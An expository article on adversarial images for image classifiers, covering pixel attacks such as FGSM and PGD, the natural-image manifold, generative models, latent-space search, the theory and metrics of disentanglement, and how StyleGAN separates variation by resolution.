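# Disentangled Generative Models and Latent-Space Search for Realistic Adversarial Images

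## Adversarial images, image generators and the natural-image manifold

An adversarial image is a picture designed to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs with a faint layer of computed noise. In one, a person still sees a panda, but the classifier labels it a gibbon. Other methods use an image generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Changing the code can turn a head, move the light or darken the hair, and a search program can look for a code whose picture the classifier gets wrong. In some generators, above all StyleGAN, which researchers at Nvidia introduced in 2018, different parts of the code control different aspects of the picture, so the search can change one aspect and leave most of the others alone. Researchers use these images to attack classifiers, to retrain them, and to work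 out which aspects of a picture a classifier relies on.

The argument for searching a generator's latent space is that a good generator produces only images that look like photographs, so the mistakes the search finds are ones a classifier could make on real photographs. Attacks that change pixels directly don't ensure that the resulting images look realistic.

### How an attack on pixels works

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers with one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns one of $K$ classes. The network computes a probability for each class and returns the most probable. A loss function $L(x, y)$ measures the network's error on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$, which is 0.01 if that probability is 99% and 4.6 if it is 1%.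 Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, using the gradient of the loss with respect to them. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image to change the image so that the loss rises.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

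$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Every pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. In their panda example $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They argue that such a small change is enough because networks behave almost linearly. If each pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight in a linear unit, the unit's output rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The effect therefore grows with $n$, even though no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. For a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels and $\epsilon = 1/255$, the output rises by about 12,000 times the average size of a weight.

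Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and keeps the result within bounds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any image that has strayed outside the allowed region back to the nearest point within it. (The attack climbs the loss; "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed.) On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used seven steps of size 2 and allowed each number to move by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A value that starts at 120 and climbs steadily reaches 128 after four steps. The fifth step takes it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128.

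The one-step attack cut a normally trained network's accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%. Training on PGD images helps only partly. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better.

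The allowed region is nearly always a ball in some $L_p$ norm, a measure of the size of a change $\delta$:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

*Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes three common versions. $L_2$ is straight-line distance. $L_\infty$, the limit as $p$ grows, is the largest change to any single number. $L_0$, which the formula does not strictly cover, counts how many numbers changed.

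### What the pixel ball leaves out and lets in

The $L_p$ ball is meant to guarantee that the label still fits. If no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, a picture of a panda still shows a panda, and nobody needs to check the label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this constraint in well over fifty papers on defences and argued that $L_p$ distance is a poor proxy for what people see. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a human but a large one in any $L_p$ norm. Convention seems to explain much of the norm's popularity. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because earlier papers had.

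A change in lighting can look realistic yet fall outside a small pixel ball. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) built a differentiable renderer, a program that computes an image from a three-dimensional scene and allows gradients to be taken through it. They used those gradients to attack the scene's lighting and the shape of its surfaces. At an $L_\infty$ distance of about 0.82, on a scale where 1 separates black from white, their relit and reshaped objects looked more realistic than images with pixel changes of the same size. Changing only the lighting made a classifier rank "miniskirt" (28%) above "t-shirt" (21%). A defence that covers only a small pixel ball offers no guarantee against such changes in lighting or shape.

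The ball also contains images that no camera would produce. At its corners, every pixel value in the photograph has moved by the full $\epsilon$, up or down independently of its neighbours, and nearly all of these images are the photograph plus static. People don't notice the static when $\epsilon$ is small, but they do when it is larger. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) raised $\epsilon$ to 0.31 on MNIST digits so that PGD would beat a defence with a mathematical guarantee against smaller changes. When people were shown an altered digit beside an untouched one, they picked out the altered digit 92.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Past 0.5 the rule fails altogether, because the attacker can then turn any picture uniformly grey, as Mądry and colleagues point out.

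### The natural-image manifold

A better search region would contain the relit t-shirt and exclude the static. The manifold hypothesis suggests that such a region exists and is very thin.

Suppose a camera slides along a rail past a statue. The camera's position determines the picture, so the pictures trace a curve through the $n$-dimensional space of pixel values. If the brightness of the lighting also varies, two numbers determine the picture, and the pictures form a surface. A manifold generalizes curves and surfaces to any dimension $k$. Near each of its points, it resembles flat $k$-dimensional space. The manifold hypothesis is that realistic images lie on or near a manifold whose dimension $k$, called the intrinsic dimension, is far smaller than $n$.

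*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) repeats two reasons for believing the manifold hypothesis. Small changes to the brightness or contrast of any photograph produce nearby images that are also plausible photographs. And pixels set at random almost never form a picture of anything, so real images must occupy a tiny part of the space. The survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports that published estimates consistently put the intrinsic dimension of images orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. The hypothesis remains controversial in its simple form, and *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) found that common image datasets fit a collection of separate manifolds of different dimensions better than a single one.

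If the hypothesis is even roughly right, pixel attacks can easily leave the manifold. On average, only a fraction $k/n$ of the squared length of a random step in pixel space lies along the manifold, and the rest points off it. The steps of PGD are not random, but nothing in the method keeps them on the manifold. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives as one explanation of why adversarial examples work that they push the input off the manifold of natural images, into regions the classifier was not trained on.

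### Three kinds of image generator

Nobody can write down an equation for the manifold. What researchers can do is train a network to produce points near it.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of two networks. The generator $G$ takes a vector $z$ of random numbers and outputs an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training photographs. They train against each other on the objective

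$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Each training round draws a batch of photographs and a batch of random vectors $z$, adjusts $D$ to distinguish real images from generated ones, then adjusts $G$ so that $D$ classifies its images as real. In theory, training ends when $G$ reproduces the data distribution exactly and $D$ can do no better than output ½ for every image. In practice, training may stop well short of that, and $G$ can map many values of $z$ to the same image. After training, $G$ alone turns a vector into an image in one pass. A basic GAN has no component that maps a photograph back to its $z$.

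The variational autoencoder has such a part. In the design of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, an encoder takes a photograph $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each coordinate of the code. The program draws a code $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \eta$, where $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an image. Writing the draw in this form lets gradients pass through it, so both networks can learn together. Training maximises

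$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)),$$

in which $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes, $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over images and $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian. The first term rewards the decoder for reconstructing the photograph. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's codes stray from the Gaussian. Keeping it small means that a fresh $z$ from the Gaussian should decode into something sensible, which is how the model makes new images.

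A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Each training step mixes Gaussian noise of a randomly chosen strength into a photograph and trains a network to predict that noise from the mixture and the strength, with squared error as the loss. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the estimated noise each time, until a clean image remains. Many versions also take a class label or a text prompt that steers the result. The starting noise serves as $z$, but it has as many numbers as the image unless the model works on a compressed version of the image. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models among the tools for making adversarial images.

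### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Once the pixel ball goes, the term "adversarial example" needs a new definition. Song and colleagues start from the set $\mathcal{I}$ of all digital images and a subset $\mathcal{O}$ of images that look realistic to people. An oracle $o(x)$, which stands for human judgment, gives the true class of any image in $\mathcal{O}$. The classifier $f$ gives an answer for any image whatever. Let $\mathcal{T} \subset \mathcal{O}$ be a set of test images. The norm-bounded adversarial examples (Song and colleagues say "perturbation-based") are

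$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}: \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \;\wedge\; f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

In words: $x$ lies close to a test image $x'$ that the classifier gets right, people see the same class in both, and the classifier gets $x$ wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

Every $x$ in $\mathcal{A}_p$ is in $\mathcal{O}$ and satisfies $o(x) \ne f(x)$. These are the only conditions for membership in $\mathcal{A}_u$, so $\mathcal{A}_p$ is a subset of $\mathcal{A}_u$. The reverse does not hold, because a new image of a stop sign with different lettering and a smaller face may be far from every test image, and if the classifier misclassifies it, it belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$ but not $\mathcal{A}_p$.

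The wider definition also covers ordinary mistakes, since it doesn't mention an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues instead define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause an error. But their list of what attackers may do in practice also supports dropping the requirement that the image stay within a small distance of an original. For example, someone on a banned list who wants to get past a face-recognition camera can wear any disguise that the guards will accept as a normal face, even if it doesn't resemble any earlier photograph. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to keep the change indistinguishable and found no compelling case.

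An image $x$ in $\mathcal{A}_p$ inherits its class from $x'$ because the two are close. $\mathcal{A}_u$ drops the ball constraint, so someone has to establish $o(x)$ for every image. Song and colleagues used a generator to produce images of a chosen class and then paid people to check them.

### From pixels to latent codes

The change of method itself fits on a line. A pixel attack searches over $x$ for an image with $f(x) \ne o(x)$. A latent search writes the image as $x = g(z)$, where $g$ is a trained generator, and looks for

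$$z \quad \text{such that} \quad f(g(z)) \ne o(g(z)).$$

Since no program can evaluate $o$, the search needs a label $y$ in its place, either the class that the generator was told to draw or the class of the starting image. It then raises the loss $L(g(z), y)$ much as PGD does. The program generates the image, runs the classifier on it and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. One further application of the chain rule carries that gradient back to the code:

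$$\nabla_z L = \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x L.$$

The program takes a step in $z$ and repeats. Liu and colleagues used the same rule with a renderer in place of $g$ and lighting in place of $z$.

The range of an ideal generator, meaning the set of all images it can produce, would be exactly $\mathcal{O}$, so every successful adversarial image would be realistic. The ranges of real generators only approximate $\mathcal{O}$, and researchers disagree about how closely.

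The search also involves far fewer variables. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 1024 × 1024 × 3 = 3,145,728 numbers, while a StyleGAN latent code has 512, which is 6,144 times fewer. Song and colleagues argue that a few hundred coordinates may well be enough for an attack, using a version of the linear argument for pixels: if the classifier's score is roughly linear in $z$, then moving each of $m$ coordinates by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by an amount proportional to $\epsilon m$. Their account is idealised and assumes a perfect generator. With the generator's other random inputs held fixed, the images the search can reach form a set of at most 512 dimensions within the pixel space of more than three million.

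## What disentanglement means and when it can be learned

What a latent search can reveal about a classifier depends on what each coordinate of the latent code controls. If moving one coordinate changes only the lighting, and the classifier then gets the picture wrong, the change in lighting caused the mistake. If the coordinate also turns the head, either change might be responsible. Pose, lighting and hair colour are factors of variation, the ways images differ. A disentangled representation keeps these factors apart, though researchers define "apart" in several ways. A theorem from 2018 shows that, in general, no method can learn such a representation from unlabelled images without further assumptions.

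### Definitions

The most common definition gives each factor its own coordinate. Let $v = (v_1, \dots, v_d)$ be the true values of the factors in an image and $z$ its code. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, write the condition as

$$z_{\pi(i)} = \phi_i(v_i) \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\pi$ reorders the coordinates and each $\phi_i$ is a smooth, invertible function of one number. The coordinates may come in any order and on any scale, but none may mix two factors. Their weaker condition, block disentanglement, requires only that a group of coordinates be an invertible function of a group of factors, with nothing leaking in from the rest. A code with two coordinates that mix the nod and the turn of a head, and respond to nothing else, meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one.

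Some factors fit badly on a single coordinate. Hue runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red, so a single number for hue has to jump somewhere. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, avoid the problem by defining disentanglement through transformations of the world. Their example is a grid containing one object, which can move horizontally, move vertically or change hue. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. The transformations form a group $\Gamma$, which splits into three subgroups, one for each kind of change. If $h$ is the map from states of the world to codes, the representation is disentangled when

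1. each transformation $\gamma$ in $\Gamma$ also acts on the codes,
2. $h(\gamma \cdot w) = \gamma \cdot h(w)$ for every state $w$, so that changing the world and then encoding it gives the same code as encoding it and then changing the code, and
3. the code space splits into subspaces, each of which changes under one subgroup and stays fixed under the others.

A subspace can have several dimensions, and its axes can point in any direction within it. In a linear disentangled representation, each transformation must also act on its subspace by matrix multiplication. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) uses this stricter definition. Storing hue $\theta$ as the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ meets the requirement because a fixed change of hue rotates the pair. When Higgins and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on the grid, it learned one coordinate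 for each kind of change, but each transformation became a shift along a line. The code was approximately disentangled, but it was not linear and did not preserve the way repeated shifts return to their starting point.

The definition also rules out some separations that seem natural, such as giving rotations about the $x$, $y$ and $z$ axes their own subspaces. Turning an object 90° about one axis and then 90° about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. The group of three-dimensional rotations is therefore not a product of rotations about the three axes, and the three angles have to share one subspace. The definition also takes the split into subgroups as given, which is a weakness because some mathematically valid splits mix colour with position. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could discover the useful split by acting in the world.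 *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary.

### Beta-VAE and InfoGAN

Two training objectives dominate the early work on learning such codes without labels. The β-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds one number, $\beta > 1$, to the objective of the variational autoencoder:

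$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)).$$

The reconstruction term pushes information about the photograph into the code, and the divergence term charges for it. If the encoder gives coordinate $j$ the mean $\mu_j$ and the spread $\sigma_j$, the charge before multiplying by $\beta$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right).$$

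A coordinate that ignores the photograph ($\mu_j = 0$, $\sigma_j = 1$) has a KL penalty of zero. One with $\mu_j = 1$ and $\sigma_j = 0.1$ has a penalty of 2.3, or 9.2 when $\beta = 4$, and is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) reports a common explanation that this penalty should help because a code with little capacity has to specialise in the factor that most improves reconstruction.

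Averaged over the photographs, the second term splits into three parts, as Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, set out:

$$I(x; z) \;+\; D_{KL}\Big(q(z) \,\Big\|\, \prod_j q(z_j)\Big) \;+\; \sum_j D_{KL}(q(z_j) \,\|\, p(z_j)).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much information the code contains about the photograph, and penalising it tends to blur the reconstructions. The middle term, the total correlation, is zero only if the coordinates are statistically independent. The last term penalises each coordinate for deviating from a Gaussian distribution. β-VAE increases the weight on all three terms, while the later FactorVAE and β-TCVAE increase it only on the total correlation.

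InfoGAN, which Chen, Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, starts from a GAN. It divides the generator's input into noise $z$ and a short code $c$, and adds a network $Q$ that estimates $c$ from the generated image:

$$\min_{G,Q} \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid G(z,c))] + H(c)\big).$$

$V$ is the usual GAN objective, which pushes the images towards realism. The expectation is high when $Q$ recovers the code from the image. The entropy $H(c)$ is constant because the designer fixes the distribution of $c$. The two terms in the bracket together give a lower bound on the mutual information between $c$ and the image, and $\lambda$ sets their weight. This bound encourages the generator to make $c$ visibly affect the image, whereas a plain GAN can ignore part of its input. No term directly requires each coordinate of $c$ to control a separate factor. Higgins and colleagues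 report that InfoGAN's training was unstable and that it often missed factors, so most later methods built on β-VAE.

### Two metrics

The mutual information gap (MIG) measures disentanglement under the definition with one factor per coordinate. For each factor, it takes the mutual information between that factor and every coordinate, subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average of the results over all factors, and a perfect score is 1.

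Suppose images differ in two independent factors, whether the head faces left or right ($a = 0$ or $1$) and whether a lamp is off or on ($b = 0$ or $1$), and both values of each factor are equally likely. The code $(a, b)$ has a MIG of 1. Now take the code $(a+b,\; a-b)$. A sum of 0 or 2 determines $a$, but half the time the sum is 1 and $a$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the first coordinate carries half a bit about $a$. The second coordinate also carries half a bit about $a$, and the same holds for $b$. The gap is therefore zero for both factors and the MIG is 0, although the two coordinates together determine $a$ and $b$ exactly.

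DCI disentanglement, from a framework by Eastwood and Williams, gives each coordinate of the code a score. To compute it, we train a model to predict every factor from the code and measure how much each coordinate contributes to each prediction. We then rescale each coordinate's contributions to add up to 1. The coordinate's score is 1 minus the entropy of these contributions, using logarithms to the base of the number of factors. With two factors, a coordinate whose contributions split 90% to 10% scores $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$, and one with an even split scores 0.

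The two metrics can disagree completely, because MIG penalises a factor for occupying two coordinates and DCI disentanglement does not. For example, four equally likely hues spaced evenly around the circle can each be stored as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Each coordinate carries 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the hue, so the MIG gap for hue is zero. If neither coordinate helps to predict any other factor, both have a DCI disentanglement score of 1. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study by Locatello and colleagues, found systematic differences between metrics of this kind. All of these metrics also need the true values of the factors, which ordinary photographs do not come with.

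### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Suppose pose $v_1$ and lighting $v_2$ are independent standard Gaussians and a generator $g$ turns them into pictures. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The joint density of $v_1$ and $v_2$ is

$$p(v_1, v_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{v_1^2 + v_2^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation changes neither that distance nor any area, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent standard Gaussians too. Now build a second generator that takes $u$ as its input, rotates it back and applies $g$. It produces the same pictures with the same probabilities. But raising $u_1$ by 1 raises pose by 0.71 and lowers lighting by 0.71. Someone who sees only the pictures, however many, cannot tell which generator made them, and so cannot tell whether the "real"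 factors are $v$ or $u$.

Locatello and colleagues proved that the same thing happens for any number of factors above one and any density of the form $p(v) = \prod_i p_i(v_i)$. There are infinitely many invertible maps $T$ such that $T(v)$ has the same distribution as $v$, yet almost everywhere each coordinate of $T(v)$ depends on every coordinate of $v$. The proof reduces the general case to the Gaussian one. Let $F_i$ be the cumulative distribution function of $v_i$ and $\Phi$ that of a standard Gaussian. Then $F_i(v_i)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $C_i(v_i) = \Phi^{-1}(F_i(v_i))$ is a standard Gaussian. Multiply the vector of these Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, and undo the first step:

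$$T(v) = C^{-1}(A\, C(v)).$$

If a method finds a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $v$, the code is entangled with respect to $T(v)$, and $v$ and $T(v)$ explain the images equally well. InfoGAN's added term doesn't remove this ambiguity. If the codes are Gaussian, a generator that rotates $c$ before using it produces the same distribution of images, and those images contain just as much information about $c$.

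The theorem covers arbitrary generators. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same researchers, notes that real data may have structure that favours the right answer, and that a method's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some solutions, may happen to match that structure. Whether existing methods have such a bias is an empirical question.

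### The experiment on 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six variants of the variational autoencoder (including β-VAE), six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. Every model had the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates. The datasets were small and controlled, so the researchers knew every factor and could compute six disentanglement metrics. One dataset, dSprites, shows simple white shapes at known positions and orientations.

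The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% to the random seed. A run with poor settings and a lucky seed often scored higher than a run with good settings and an unlucky seed. Quantities that a user could compute without labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not clearly indicate which models were disentangled. When the researchers picked settings on one labelled dataset and used them on another, with the same metric on both, the transferred settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials. MIG and DCI disentanglement correlated strongly here, so the choice between those two metrics doesn't seem to explain the poor results.

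Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result because few of their models were well disentangled. The experiment also did not include GANs, so it is indirect evidence about generators like StyleGAN.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

A model is identifiable if enough data would determine its factors, apart from their order and a separate rescaling of each. Restoring identifiability requires some reason to prefer $v$ to the rotated code $u$.

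If an invertible matrix mixes independent factors and at most one is Gaussian, the data determine the factors up to order and scale. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) reviews this classical result for independent component analysis (ICA), a method that looks for independent sources behind mixed signals. For example, two uniform factors fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, in which a high value of one coordinate restricts the other, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. But image generators aren't linear, and the map $T$ works for uniform factors too.

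An auxiliary variable is an extra observation attached to each image, such as a label or the time of day. Suppose each photograph is labeled indoor or outdoor, and pose and lighting are independent within each group. Pose has a variance of 1 in both groups, while lighting has a variance of 1 indoors and 4 outdoors. The covariance of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is half the pose variance minus half the lighting variance, which is 0 indoors and −1.5 outdoors, so only the unrotated code $v$ has independent coordinates in both groups. Paired images can also distinguish the two codes. If two photographs share their lighting but differ in pose, one coordinate of $v$ changes between them and both coordinates of $u$ change, so a method that favors codes with fewer changed coordinates will reject $u$.

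Interventions, which change how some of the hidden factors vary, provide similar information. For example, a robot might move one joint while a camera records it. Existing proofs that recover every factor separately often need interventions that isolate one factor at a time. Acartürk and colleagues instead recover the affected factors as a block, without separating them from one another, which lets them allow interventions on several unknown factors at once. Their result requires that the interventions are varied enough and that the affected factors do not depend on any factor outside the block.

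All of this requires data beyond the photographs themselves. The alternative is to assume something about the decoder, which maps factors to images.

### Three results from 2026

Simon and colleagues assume functional orthogonality: each factor changes the image in a direction of pixel space at right angles to the direction of every other factor. With $g$ as the map from factors to images,

$$\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial v_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial g}{\partial v_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \ne j.$$

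This usually rules out the rotated code. If $j_1$ and $j_2$ are the image changes for pose and lighting, the changes for $u_1$ and $u_2$ are $(j_1 - j_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(j_1 + j_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Their dot product is $\frac{1}{2}(\|j_1\|^2 - \|j_2\|^2)$, which is zero only if pose and lighting change the image by equal amounts. Cases like that require a second assumption, about the factors themselves. Simon and colleagues prove identifiability when the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. They also prove it for dependent factors if they have bounded ranges and every combination of their values can occur. The coordinates $(x, y)$ of a ball on a rectangular field meet that condition, but its distance and angle from the centre do not, because the largest distances occur only towards the corners. Both proofs also require $g$ to be invertible and very smooth, and exclude effects that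 appear only when several factors vary together.

Simon and colleagues tested the idea on 720 normalizing flows (invertible networks that compute exact probabilities), using synthetic data with up to nine factors. Flows with and without a penalty for non-orthogonal directions fitted the data equally well, but only those with the penalty came close to recovering the factors. A second experiment may explain why β-VAE works as well as it does. Its encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate, which indirectly pushes the decoder towards orthogonality. When they replaced this noise with a more flexible distribution, the average DCI score on 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes, fell from 0.53 to 0.18, and the MIG from 0.23 to 0.06.

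The impossibility theorem concerns arbitrary generators, and Locatello and colleagues had allowed that suitable inductive biases might be enough to learn disentanglement. Functional orthogonality is such a bias, so the paper's results are compatible with the theorem, although the paper presents them as a challenge to it. Whether functional orthogonality holds for pose and lighting in real photographs is a separate question, and enforcing it efficiently on high-dimensional data remains an open problem.

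Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, ask for less than exact recovery. They call a representation statistically identifiable if retraining gives the same one up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if it matches the true factors. Suppose the network's final outputs are determined by the data, and its decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$. Then two trained networks have the same codes up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

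$$\epsilon = c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L + L^2},$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the network. The square root is 0.14 for $L = 0.01$ and already 0.46 for $L = 0.1$, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the decoder distorts distances. Applying ICA to the codes then removes the unknown rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the coordinates open, with a further bounded error. None of this ensures that the coordinates are the true factors. For that, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the real process behind the images nearly preserves distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly.

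The resulting method trains an ordinary autoencoder and runs ICA on its codes. Across four datasets, it scored 0.65 on modularity, a measure of whether each coordinate encodes only one factor, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.39 for the autoencoder without ICA. On the one dataset of real photographs, which shows a robot arm, it scored 0.44 and β-VAE scored 0.45. The comparison used labels to choose the best models, so a user without labels might not match these scores.

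Cunningham drops the global generator altogether. Riemannian ICA takes a probability density for the data and a metric, a rule for measuring distances around each point, which could come from a trained encoder. Around a chosen image it sets up coordinates along shortest paths and asks whether they are independent to second order, meaning that the matrix of second derivatives of the log density is diagonal at that image. Cunningham proves that this matrix equals

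$$\mathcal{D} = \nabla^2 \log \rho - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathrm{Ric},$$

where $\rho$ is the density relative to the volume that the metric defines and $\mathrm{Ric}$, the Ricci curvature, corrects for the curvature of the space. Some choice of axes always makes the matrix diagonal, and if its eigenvalues are all different, that choice is unique up to order and sign. For two standard Gaussians in flat space, both eigenvalues are −1, so every rotation qualifies and the old ambiguity returns.

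In tests with about 32 sources on four curved or flat spaces, the method recovered the sources with a correlation of 1.00, while standard linear ICA ranged from 0.38 to 0.99 depending on how the data were represented. However, the method was given the true density and metric, which are unknown for photographs. It also requires too much computation for typical pretrained encoders, and even a successful result would describe only the neighbourhood of one image.

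### Generators trained without labels

The 45-degree example also applies to a GAN with independent Gaussian inputs. The training objective depends only on the images the generator produces, so a generator with rotated inputs gets exactly the same score. The objective therefore doesn't favor a generator in which one input coordinate controls only lighting. The architecture might, and the StyleGAN paper argues, using two metrics it introduced, that the model's mapped space W is less entangled than its input space Z. Because this is a claim about a trained network, it has to be supported by measurements. If GANs vary between training runs as much as the autoencoders of Locatello and colleagues did, a good score for one network is weak evidence about the next one trained the same way.

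Photographs don't come with factor values, so MIG and DCI can't be computed on them directly. A researcher can instead change one coordinate, generate images before and after, and have people or separate classifiers record which attributes changed. For an adversarial search, the most important attribute is the true class. A block of coordinates that doesn't change the true class is enough, so full disentanglement isn't necessary. The block could mix pose with lighting, but a researcher then couldn't tell from the search which of the two had fooled the classifier.

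## How StyleGAN separates variation by resolution

A traditional GAN generator receives its latent code only at the first layer. StyleGAN feeds the code to every layer, and its layers work at increasing resolutions, from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024 pixels. Changing the code at the low-resolution layers can turn a head, while changing it at the high-resolution layers can recolour the hair without moving the head. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, obtained this separation without labels by redesigning the generator and leaving the discriminator and loss unchanged. Their main test set was FFHQ, 70,000 photographs of faces they collected from Flickr.

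### From latent code to image

StyleGAN produces one image as follows.

1. The program draws $z$, a vector of 512 random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. Z is the space of these vectors.
2. The mapping network $f$, which has eight fully connected layers, turns $z$ into another vector of 512 numbers, $w = f(z)$. These vectors belong to the space W.
3. For each layer of a second network, the synthesis network $g$, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns $w$ into a style. The style consists of two numbers, a scale and a bias, for each of the layer's feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position.
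4. The synthesis network starts from a learned block of 512 feature maps, each 4 × 4, which is the same for every image.
5. Two layers process the maps at 4 × 4, two more at 8 × 8, and so on up to 1024 × 1024. Nine resolutions with two layers each make 18 layers. Each layer applies a convolution, which computes a new value at each position from the values nearby, then adds noise, applies a nonlinear function and finally applies the style.
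6. A last convolution converts the feature maps into red, green and blue values.

At first Karras and colleagues also kept the usual input layer, but removing it hardly changed image quality. Without it, any difference between two images generated with the same noise has to come through the styles.

A layer's resolution limits what its style can change. At 4 × 4, each position covers a block of 256 × 256 pixels in the final image, so the layer controls features as large as the outline of a head. At 1024 × 1024, a convolution combines only neighbouring pixels, so it can change a colour or sharpen an edge but can't move a nose.

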